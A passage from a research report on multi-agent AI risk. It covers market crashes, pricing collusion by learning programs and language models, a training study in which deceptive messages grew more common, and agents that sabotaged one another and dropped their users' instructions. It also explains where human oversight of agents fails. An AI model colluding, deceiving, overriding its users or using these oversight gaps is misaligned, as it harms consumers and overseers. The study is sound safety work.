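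Knight's case is more informative about oversight. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The market carried on, but the losses took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year the firm had combined with another trading firm.

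### The crypto cascade of October 2025

Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no end date. The trader puts down a deposit and controls a much larger position. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000. A 10 per cent fall in the price would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software closes the position a little earlier, perhaps after a 9 per cent fall. Some exchanges let traders hold positions worth 125 times their deposit, and a 0.8 per cent fall is then enough to wipe out the deposit.

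These automatic closures can trigger more closures. Garcia Seuma (2026) explains in *Where does the criticality live?* that the software sells at whatever price it can get, which pushes the price down and forces it to close the next trader's position. On 10 October 2025, an unexpected announcement of 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese imports to the United States set off the largest cascade on record. Within a few hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts. The data company CoinGecko put forced closures in the worst minute at $3.21 billion.

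The one direct measurement of this cascade suggests that forced sales triggered too few further sales to create a runaway loop. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), Garcia Seuma used data from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every position and forced sale, to calculate how far forced sales moved the price and how many more sales each fall triggered. During the first half-hour, $1 billion of forced sales would have lowered the price by about 3.3 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall forced about $59 million of further sales. Each dollar of forced selling therefore led directly to about 20 cents more, which is a branching ratio of 0.2, far below the runaway threshold of 1. At that ratio, an initial dollar of forced sales would grow to only about $1.25 in total.

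On this reading, most of the damage came from one shock hitting many traders who had made the same bet, which is closer to a common-cause failure than to a chain reaction. About 88 per cent of the forced selling on Hyperliquid after the crash began happened within 30 minutes.

This result may not hold beyond Hyperliquid, for two reasons. Hyperliquid has an emergency fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market, and it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million of forced sales in the worst minute. Exchanges without such a fund may have had a higher ratio. More importantly, a forced sale on one exchange can lower the price on all the others, and Garcia Seuma did not measure that wider loop, which could have been much stronger than the loop within Hyperliquid. The paper also gives a cruder estimate of 0.12, but this counts every sale in the first half-hour as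 part of the original shock, so it would miss a chain reaction that ended within that time.

Faulty prices added to the trouble on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.65 there, and CoinGecko says this triggered further closures. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that the token stayed close to a dollar elsewhere and concludes that no single actor was to blame. Binance said the crash came before the token's fall, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). But the exchange acknowledged "technical issues" and soon offered customers another $300 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

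The cascade ended partly because exchanges intervened and partly because so many vulnerable positions were gone. One intervention was to close the positions of traders who were winning, which an exchange can do when it cannot sell losing positions for enough to cover what it owes. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes a large number of closures within five minutes. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid's method cost the winners between $45 million and $51.7 million more than was necessary. Unlike the worst trades of 2010, these closures were designed to be irreversible.

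Prices partly recovered within days. Bitcoin had fallen from $122,600 to below $105,000, but by Monday it was back near $115,000, according to Weiss (2025) in *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*. A year later, offers to buy and sell bitcoin close to the current price were worth about 75 per cent more than on the day of the crash, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026). Offers to buy and sell smaller coins were still shrinking, but that decline had started before the crash, so it is hard to know how much of it the crash caused.

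### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined whether it raised prices. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they searched each station's price records for an abrupt change in the patterns that suggest automated pricing. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software spread, which makes it more likely that the software caused them.

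They also had to account for the possibility that stations with unusual prospects were more likely to adopt the software, for example because they already expected higher profits. They therefore used adoption decisions by each petrol brand's headquarters to predict whether its stations would adopt, since a headquarters is less likely to be reacting to conditions on one street.

Assad and the same colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competition. In markets with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. That is a rise in the margin, not the pump price, so a station that had been making 10 cents a litre would make 12.8.

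This pattern is good evidence of interaction. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting customer behaviour better, stations with no rivals should have gained too, as should the first of two rival stations to adopt it. A likely explanation is that each program responds quickly to the other's prices. If a rival will match a price cut almost immediately, the cut attracts few extra customers, so a station has little reason to make it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also discuss the possibility that a software supplier can become a hub through which its customers coordinate. The researchers know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively, and Clark and Ershov say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

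This looks more like the bad equilibrium described in the previous section than a runaway loop, because margins rose and then had no obvious reason to keep rising. But nothing observed in the study stopped the effect, and no market crash alerted drivers to it. A driver paying a couple of cents more per litre could easily blame the oil price. Economists needed years of price data to find the effect, and they still had to infer who was using the software.

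### AI agents with different owners

The programs in these cases mostly followed fairly simple rules, whereas AI agents can make plans, write to one another and change their methods. The most relevant evidence would therefore be cases in which agents with different owners caused harm by interacting. Well-documented examples of such cases from 2026 seem scarce, and the incidents that made the news were mostly of other kinds.

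In September, Google confirmed that its models had attacked outside companies during testing in May. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a model had been told to attack a fictional company, but three breaches occurred at real ones. This was serious, but the harm went from Google's models to the companies and did not depend on a feedback loop between agents.

The nearest match is an Anthropic experiment described in Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). Anthropic put several agents on the same computer system and told them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without telling them about one another. Within four hours of detecting one another, the agents were treating the interference as deliberate and shutting down each other's work. This was a real escalating loop, but Anthropic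 ran all the agents and had set up the conflict.

The shortage of cases may mean that such failures are still rare, or that people don't recognise them. An owner who sees only their own agent's actions would tend to record a bad outcome as an ordinary error or as somebody else's fault. Investigators of the Flash Crash had complete trading records and legal powers but still took until 30 September to publish their findings, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

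### How much reassurance to take from this

The Flash Crash is strong evidence for steps 1 and 2. The German study supports step 1, and the crypto cascade supports step 2, though less clearly than its size suggests. None of these cases came close to step 5, and the two crashes ended within hours. This supports the view that society will cope.

But containment in 2010 depended on all E-mini trading taking place on one exchange, where a single safeguard could stop it. American shares traded in about a dozen places, and their prices stayed erratic after the E-mini had begun to recover. Crypto trading in 2025 had no pause that applied across exchanges. It also helped in 2010 that the damage consisted largely of entries in financial records, which exchanges could cancel or compensate for, unlike a failed power grid or a contaminated water supply.

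There have also been too few cases to show that the risk is negligible. Markets have had other flash events, including one in US government bonds in 2014 and one in sterling in 2016. Suppose there had been 30 and people had contained them all. If each had a 10 per cent chance of getting out of control, the chance of containing all 30 would still be about 4 per cent. A clean record of that length makes a much higher risk unlikely, but it isn't enough to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a negligible one, and that difference matters a great deal when the outcome could be a global catastrophe.

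Any list of past interaction failures includes only those that people survived, because nobody would be around to study one that had killed everyone. But people would have survived and remembered many disasters far worse than the Flash Crash, so the absence of such disasters from the record is some evidence that they are not common.

The biggest difficulty is that the systems have changed. The fund's program in 2010 could not look for another place to sell when the exchange paused trading, or persuade anyone to resume it. A capable AI agent might be able to do both if that helped it finish its task. The five-second pause worked in 2010, but it is much less clear how well it would work against such agents.

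## What do experiments with groups of AI agents show?

Researchers can run AI agents in a simulated market and change one thing at a time, such as removing an agent, to find out whether a harm needed several systems or would have happened with one. They can't do this with a real event like the Flash Crash. Their experiments give good support to step 1, because groups of agents do fail in ways that their members would not alone. But many of these failures shrink or disappear when researchers change the instructions, the information or the model, and some large groups cooperate well.

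### How simple programs learned to keep prices high

German petrol stations earned higher margins when both local rivals used pricing software, but economists could not inspect the software to see why. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built their own pricing programs and let them compete in a simulated market. They compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that round by changing only its own price.

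The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of recent prices. The entry estimates the profit that will follow, now and later. After each round, the program revises the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

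Here α sets how fast the program revises its estimates, and δ is the weight it gives to profit one round later. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

A made-up example shows how this can keep prices high. Suppose a high price earns a program 5 a round and δ is 0.95. Holding that price forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 100. If the program cuts its price, it takes customers from its rival and earns 8 this round. If the rival does not react, the program's earnings from the next round on are still worth 100, so the cut is worth 8 + 0.95 × 100, or 103, and the program learns to cut. If the rival responds with several rounds of low prices, those later earnings might be worth only 90. The cut is then worth 8 + 0.95 × 90, or 93.5, and the program learns to keep its price high.

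Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and they had no way to communicate. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

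This is an interaction failure, because a punishment needs a rival to carry it out. High prices alone would have been weaker evidence. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory of past rounds also kept prices up. These programs could not punish anyone, so they may have failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

The practical objection was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change a day, even 100,000 rounds would take about 270 years. The result also depends on the type of program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning programs in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million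 rounds, prices were at or near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 possible pairings, which include each program paired with a copy of itself. The clearest exception was a program that kept prices near the maximum when paired with its copy.

### Language models collude faster

The speed objection does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers a language model to set its prices. After every round, each model saw both prices and its own sales. Its instructions, written in everyday language, told it to seek long-term profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was a computer, and the models could not message each other. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level.

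Fish and colleagues found that changing a few lines of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to what a monopolist would have made.

The first set of instructions also led the models to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about price wars from another session. The model then set substantially higher prices, so the reasoning was at least part of the cause. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

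Agents can also avoid competing in ways other than fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply and ended up dividing the market between them.

### What makes high prices collapse

Most of these experiments used two nearly identical sellers, but real competitors differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time. Each condition was run ten times with a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, for up to 1,000 rounds, and some were repeated five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far average prices ended above or below the competitive level. A "patient" seller aims for long-term profit, and an "impatient" one mainly for immediate profit.

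| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | +22% | +57% |
| Two impatient | About 0% | −29% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Three patient | +36% | Not tested |
| Four patient | +11% | Not tested |
| Five patient | +3% | Not tested |
| One patient, against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | +8% | Not tested |
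| One large and one small model, both patient | +21% | Not tested |
| Two patient, told to avoid collusion | Not tested | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, and the DeepSeek results largely support this. The GPT-5-mini results offer weaker support. Differences between the sellers lowered GPT-5-mini's prices too, but they still ended further above the competitive level than the prices of two identical DeepSeek sellers. Differences in model size alone did not reduce collusion, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

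Telling the models to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. Two impatient sellers ended up at the same level without that instruction, so it may have worked by making the models stop planning ahead. Either way, such a large effect suggests that these models have no fixed tendency to collude. But the firms that write the instructions profit from high prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little reason to include this one, and that regulators would find it hard to check.

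The information the models see also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices in their harsh market. When the model set a price every round from a full record of both sellers' past prices, two such agents kept prices high. When it updated its pricing plan only every 25 rounds, from a summary of its own results, prices fell close to cost. They then changed the features one at a time, with five runs for each change. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary, though individual runs varied widely.

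Outside competition sometimes brought high prices down. In one match, a learning program that had access to its rival's prices kept its own just below the language model's high price and earned 71 per cent of the total profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped charging the high price and both prices fell. Sceptics of catastrophe expect this sort of correction, though here it depended on a rival that kept undercutting.

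Experiments conflict on whether larger groups of sellers collude. Keppo and colleagues found no sustained collusion among five sellers. But in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic did not report how far prices rose or how often the agents colluded, so the result shows that larger groups can collude but not that they usually do.

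### Competing for an audience

Sellers also compete through what they say. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini played the 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new cases for each task.

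The table gives the results for the second version. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had no effect on the model's appeal. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o classified as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
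| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 189 per cent. But most of the starting rates were low, and in sales the increase was only three or four extra misleading pitches per thousand. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gains in popularity do not always come with more deception.

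The paper's opening summary oversimplifies the trade-off. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deception by 5.7 per cent. The summary's election figures also combine results from two different models.

El and Zou also tested whether the gain in sales appeal carried over to real people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This suggests the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones, at least for sales.

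This experiment is weaker evidence of interaction failure than the pricing studies. Both competing messages came from the model in training, so no separate rival was adapting to it. A single seller that trained its model to please customers might well get the same result. The result came from the training objective, which rewarded appeal and did not penalise falsehood. Rivalry could make the problem worse if each firm had to match the other's exaggerations, but El and Zou did not test two separately trained models that kept adapting to each other.

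### Shared resources and marketplaces

A shared resource gives each user a reason to take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a river they could pollute. The resource recovered if they all held back. Most models used it up, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was important to success.

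Anthropic saw a faster version of the same problem when it asked agents to manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, many agents doing this at once made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The flood was also partly a common-cause failure, because the agents were copies of the same model and tended to have the same idea. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate workspaces the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents built on different models would probably vary more. The system's design mattered too, since a limit on each agent's requests would have prevented the flood whatever the agents decided.

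Some failures that seem to come from interaction begin with a weakness in a single agent. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller much more than making a better offer. A test of one shopping agent could reveal this bias, but interaction makes it more harmful by giving sellers a reason to compete on speed instead of quality. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related work by Affonso (2026), in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of AI shoppers. Their strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers, without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

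### Teams that share a goal

The largest success so far is in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents divided the work through a shared database, and no researcher directed them while they worked.

In September, dozens of agents under one researcher had taken 11 days to produce the first such proof. The larger team generated a third as much text and produced a proof a seventh as long. This comparison doesn't cleanly test whether bigger teams work better, because the larger team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof.

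The conditions also suited cooperation. All the agents had the same goal, and software checked every step of the proof, so a false result could not spread through the team as it might in a business or a newsroom. The agents had no internet access, and a separate program checked each command before it ran.

Even so, cooperation depended on the right tools and enough computing resources. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, reports that early attempts at the September proof failed because agents lost track of progress and repeated one another's work. The problem went away once the agents shared a map of which results depended on which others. Martin describes tests with 100 agents on one machine, where more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the agents had used up its memory, storage or processing power. Giving each agent its own machine removed that problem.

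Letting agents work as a team sometimes adds little. Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 pieces of open-source software for security flaws, with a forum where they could share ideas and check one another's findings. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team generated about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were in parts of the software that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Using both methods was still useful, because only 12 flaws were found by both.

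The clearest failure of teamwork came in a test where agents had to pool what they knew. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, less than the 50 per cent they could have reached by tossing a coin and all voting for the result.

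The comparison with a single agent shows that the models could solve the problem and that working as a group caused the failure. The groups settled on what everyone already knew, a mistake human groups also make. This result supports a broader claim in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

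### Do newer models cooperate better?

In several of Anthropic's tests, they do. The most striking is the "turf war" described earlier, in which agents fought over which language to use for a program. Anthropic put three copies of a model in each trial and ran 120 trials per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended with one agent forcing the others out or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce.

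The instructions made some conflict unavoidable, but the agents used methods they had not been told to use, such as disabling one another's accounts and disguising their own software as a rival's. This was an interaction failure, because a single agent with the same task would have had nobody to fight. The choice of model greatly affected how the conflict ended.

Agents built on Mythos 5 and another strong model, Mythos Preview, often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to drop. For someone worried about human oversight, that is not obviously better than a stalemate that a person has to resolve.

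Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, with mixed results. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

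Better cooperation between agents can harm others, as when sellers in the pricing experiments cooperated to keep prices above the competitive level. GPT-5-mini kept prices further above that level than DeepSeek-R1 did, but the two models differ in too many ways to conclude that greater ability was the reason. The results so far fit Hammond and colleagues' prediction that more capable systems would coordinate better. They are also consistent with their concern about collusion, but Mythos 5's truces are evidence against their concern about conflict. Anthropic ran most of the tests of newer models on its own systems, with every agent in a group built on the same model, so it is unclear whether agents from rival companies would be as likely to reach a truce.

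### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

The most obvious limit of these experiments is their length. The Fermat team worked for little more than a day, and the game builders for half a day. The gradual scenarios take place over years, during which firms replace models, staff forget old skills and other businesses come to rely on the results. Even within a short experiment, the stopping point can affect the result. Bichler and colleagues would have recorded stable high prices if they had ended one match after 150 rounds instead of 300. Similarly, the five sellers that had not colluded after 1,000 rounds might have colluded later.

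The experiments also lack real stakes. A simulated seller that loses money does not go bankrupt, and its owner does not complain to the software supplier. The experiments could therefore overstate the danger, because a firm would probably shut down agents that were sabotaging one another. They could also understate it, because a firm profiting from high prices would have a good reason to leave its agents alone. Martin's team also worked within strict technical limits that a company in a hurry might skip.

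The largest gap in these experiments is the human response. Simulated customers rarely boycott a seller, and no simulated regulator opens an investigation, so the experiments cannot test the claim that society would push back. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) partly fills the gap by having people set prices in competition with learning programs. The results varied greatly because people chose different strategies. But those people were competing sellers who knew they were in a market. A shopper who pays a few pence too much, or a voter who reads a slightly false post, may not know there is anything to respond to.

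## Can human oversight keep up as systems multiply?

A company that runs AI agents knows more about them than that shopper or voter does, but it can still miss what they are doing. Step 3 of the argument is that this problem gets worse as systems grow in number and speed. The evidence supports this claim for the standard form of oversight, in which a person approves an agent's actions one at a time. The evidence is less clear for designs in which software handles routine checks and people make only a few important decisions.

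### The five parts of oversight

Splitting Chin and colleagues' control loop into five parts helps show where scale causes trouble. Oversight fails if any one of these parts fails: seeing, understanding, deciding, having the power to act, or acting in time.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues looked for weak points in a typical AI company that uses agents to write its own code. They borrowed methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and listed eight hazards, or conditions that could lead to serious losses. They worked from public documents, so these are ways oversight could fail, not failures they observed.

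Monitoring becomes harder because there is too much for people to review. One of the eight hazards is that critical monitoring data passes only through automated filters before it reaches a person. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, one AI model flags worrying activity, a second automated stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest, and people read perhaps a few dozen cases a week. If the software discards an important case, the reviewers have no way of knowing.

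Agents usually explain their work, but their explanations can make the work harder to understand. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check that the code does what the agent intended, without asking whether the intention was sound. Carlucci and colleagues note that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, their work also shapes the reviewer's idea of what is normal.

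Someone must be responsible for deciding. With several layers of review, each reviewer may assume another will deal with the problem. The public documents name an executive who can let staff use a new model before its full audit is complete, but they don't name anyone who can pause or restrict a model. Companies may have such a person without saying so.

People can lose the power to act even when an agent has a stop button. The agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops, or so many systems may depend on it that nobody can safely switch it off. Such dependence is another of the eight hazards, and it becomes more likely as companies connect more systems.

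Finally, agents may work faster than people can detect a problem and step in. The public documents suggest that about half an hour passes between the end of an agent's session and a person's review of a flagged case. In that time, an agent that takes one action a minute could take 30 more, and a thousand such agents could take 30,000.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a company has a thousand agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 60,000 actions an hour in total. If each review takes 30 seconds, checking every action requires 500 reviewers working at once. Covering this around the clock would take about 2,100 people working 40 hours a week. Few companies would pay for that, since they use agents largely to save labour.

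Checking a random 1 per cent of actions needs only five reviewers at a time. How much they catch depends on the kind of fault. If 100 actions are bad, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so it has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

| Fault | Chance that a 1% sample reveals it |
|---|---|
| One bad action | 1% |
| The same fault in 100 actions | 63% |
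| The same fault in 500 actions | 99% |
| Two actions by different agents that are harmful only together | 0.01% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. Sampling is good at catching repeated faults but poor at catching a rare, decisive one, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a database. It is even worse at catching an interaction failure that a reviewer could recognise only by seeing both agents' actions. Reviewers also check actions only after they have happened. On average, a recurring fault will have happened about 100 times before the sample includes it, which is too late if the first occurrence did the damage.

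The company can add agents without adding reviewers and still be as likely to catch a fault that all the agents share. If it grows to 10,000 agents and keeps five reviewers, they can check only 0.1 per cent of actions, but a shared fault will also occur ten times as often, so the chance of finding it is still 63 per cent. The company would, however, have to add reviewers in proportion to agents to keep the same chance of catching a single decisive action.

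### How well do people supervise machines?

People often trust automated advice too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security reviewers, distinguishes two resulting errors: following bad advice and missing a problem the machine did not flag.

Some of the clearest evidence on the effects of bad AI advice comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46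 per cent. The AI was simulated and made many mistakes, so these figures do not show how often a real product would mislead doctors.

Doctors can also benefit from AI advice while sometimes trusting it too readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. This comparison rests on few cases, but it suggests that the reasons an agent gives for a bad action could make a reviewer more likely to approve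 it.

The size of the bias varies greatly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in only about 7 per cent of cases in pathology, the examination of tissue samples. Time pressure did not make it more common, but may have made the resulting errors worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work.

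The most direct evidence on agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A full-time reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each request would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

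The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than a real user. But fatigue cannot fully explain their errors, because they missed about five dangerous commands in six even early in a session. If the company's five reviewers did no better than these testers overall, their chance of catching a fault repeated 100 times would fall from 63 per cent to about 13 per cent.

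In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this alone does not prove carelessness, but 62 per cent of users have turned off at least some of them. By contrast, people reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they supervise better when a decision seems worth their time, although rejecting an unwanted plan is also easier than spotting a dangerous command.

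People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of Anthropic's findings, reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to another repost, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they step in more when something seems unusual. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the figures do not show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

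The same shift is happening in other professions. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, found that workers using generative AI spent more of their time supervising tasks and less doing them. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a bot's conversations instead of talking to customers. The companies mostly changed the tasks within existing jobs. Some of the new work is tedious checking, and some requires more skill than before. Agents appeared only near the end of the research, so the study is better evidence that demand for supervision is growing than that people can meet it.

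Giving people more to review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but whose reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When software sent this reviewer every action in a test set, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64 per cent of actions that it rated riskiest, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, including those that the software had approved itself. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

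### How oversight could scale

Air traffic controllers and power grid operators already supervise complex systems without approving every step. Companies could supervise agents in a similar way, starting with limits on their combined activity. For example, a company could cap how much its agents spend or how many files they delete in an hour, with an alarm at half the cap. The cap would work even if nobody understood why the agents were approaching it. It could also stop some interaction failures that reviewing actions one at a time would miss. But somebody has to know in advance what to limit, and one company's cap does not cover another company's agents. A slow harm, such as the rise in German petrol margins, might never trigger an alarm.

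Staged permissions let agents take routine actions freely but require a person's approval for serious ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives Amazon's agent service as an example. Users can simply confirm straightforward actions, and they take back control of others to change the details or add information. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. If one action in a thousand needed review, the company with 60,000 actions an hour would have 60 to check, and one person could spend a minute on each. But someone or something must first identify the serious actions, and a disastrous one may look routine.

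Better agents also need less frequent checks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how many steps an agent can take before the chance that all of them are correct falls below a chosen target. If each step has probability p of being correct, given that the earlier ones were, then the probability that L steps are all correct is p^L.

| Chance that each step is correct | Steps allowed for a 50% chance of no errors | Steps allowed for a 90% chance of no errors |
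|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |

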